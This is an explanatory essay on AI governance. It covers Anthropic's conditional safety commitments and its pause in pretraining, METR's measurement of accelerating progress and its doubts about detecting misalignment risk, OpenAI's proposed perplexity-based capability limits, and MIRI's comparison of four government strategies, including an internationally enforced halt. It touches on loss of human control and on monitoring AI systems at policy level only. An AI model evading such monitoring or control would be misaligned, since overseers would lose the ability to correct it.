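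Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, because it can measure the pace of progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic warned in its first filing, in October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened. If a faster trend takes eight months to show up and new safeguards take six months to build, a company that waits for the trend needs 14 months between the start of the acceleration and the danger, while one with a reliable forecast needs only six.

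Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, however. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR reported that redactions kept it from describing some of the company's forecasts. Even the measurements of past progress were ambiguous. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations thought it probably had not. METR had separately doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment. A commitment that depends on whether a threshold has been crossed will often have to rely on judgments like these.

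At this threshold, Anthropic's policy called for ambitious security research, more thorough records of the company's AI development, systematic tests of alignment and outside review, but it did not require Anthropic to stop. The promises to delay apply to particular highly capable models, and Anthropic had not said any existing model qualified. Zinner reports that the company was still evaluating the implications.

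Three weeks later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security. The delay let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, but he had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developments over the previous few months had convinced him that progress had to slow.

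This is evidence that a company can respond without a formal promise, even just after selling shares to the public. But Anthropic will wait only 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level after it begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while the longer waits would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Anthropic calls its waiting period an experiment and may extend it.

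Amodei also wants a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and limit the speed of AI development. Unlike a company's own policy, a law could bind a developer that would rather continue, and it would bind competitors too. Legislators would decide whether it passed, so for Anthropic the outcome would be partly a matter of luck.

### Limits on capability

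At the end of November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of conditional commitment. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They would stop at a limit by default and continue only with good evidence, whereas a promise to pause at a warning sign lets them continue until someone finds such a sign.

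The limits need a measure of capability that every company can use. Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining, which is called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.3 in this example. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

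Perplexity has the advantages of being a single number and being available early. A developer knows it by the end of pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent, and Kaplan agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be at that stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

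In his December 4 reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much such a limit would miss. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models behave the same way, progress that now takes a year would take only about 23 months under a fixed limit. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if companies moved all their effort to other kinds of training.

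The other half of the proposal, the rule for when companies can continue, is less developed. Pachocki would let them pass a limit once their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone, but no single number measures that ability. Companies could agree on a measure of capability that determines when they all stop, but each might still decide for itself when it was safe to start again.

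### Four strategies compared

Individual companies' plans don't settle what governments should do with the evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, compares four possible responses. The table groups the main conditions each response would need.

| Strategy | Favorable facts | Favorable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Light touch: governments leave AI mostly to companies | Alignment is easy enough for competing companies, and defenses against misuse keep up | Companies take care without being forced to |
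| US national project: the United States races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | Researchers can solve alignment at racing speed, and the American lead is large enough | The government keeps its models secure and does not abuse its power, and rivals do not go to war |
| Threat of sabotage: countries deter one another from racing by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Countries can detect dangerous projects and disrupt them in time | Leaders keep the conflict from escalating |
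| Off switch and halt: countries build the means to restrict dangerous AI, then stop its development together | Inspectors can find enough of the chips and research that dangerous AI needs | The major powers agree, comply and keep the agreement in force |

Barnett and Scher favor the off switch and halt, and think the other three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They start from the view that the present course will probably end badly. A reader who thinks Anthropic's optimistic scenario is likely would consider the conditions for a light touch much easier to meet, and would think a halt risks losing more.

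The first two strategies need alignment to be fairly easy, or at least solvable quickly. A halt does not depend on this, so it is the only one of the four designed for the pessimistic scenario. It relies instead on political choices that may be just as unlikely. It also postpones the technical problem, so countries would eventually have to solve alignment or keep the halt going indefinitely.

Governments could build an off switch without committing to use it. They could register chips, train inspectors and pass the necessary laws while still unsure how hard alignment is, and never order a halt if the evidence turned out well. In Dewar's terms, the off switch is a hedging action. It would cost far less than a halt, though rivals might distrust it and a government could misuse the powers it created. It would also take years to build, so governments would have to begin before they had clear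 evidence of needing it. Anthropic's 2023 plan for the pessimistic scenario was to sound the alarm so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. That plan works only if those institutions already have a way to prevent it.
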